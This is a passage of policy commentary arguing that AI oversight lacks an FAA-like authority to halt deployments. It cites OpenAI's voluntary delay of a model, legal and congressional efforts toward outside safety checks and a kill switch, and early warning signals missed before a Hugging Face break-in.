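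AI falls furthest short on one condition, the authority to stop a deployment. The FAA can ground aircraft, whereas OpenAI chose to delay Astra and told the White House voluntarily. In September Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Some members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, described in *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks* from Rep. Lieu's office. Until a court or Congress acts, the decision to stop is mainly the developer's.

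An AI regulator would need to hear about problems early as well as have that power, since the FAA had it and still let the 737 MAX fly after the first crash. OpenAI has acknowledged that some signals before the Hugging Face break-in could have triggered an earlier response. Someone with the power to stop the tests and no product to delay might have acted on those signals in late May, six weeks before the attack.
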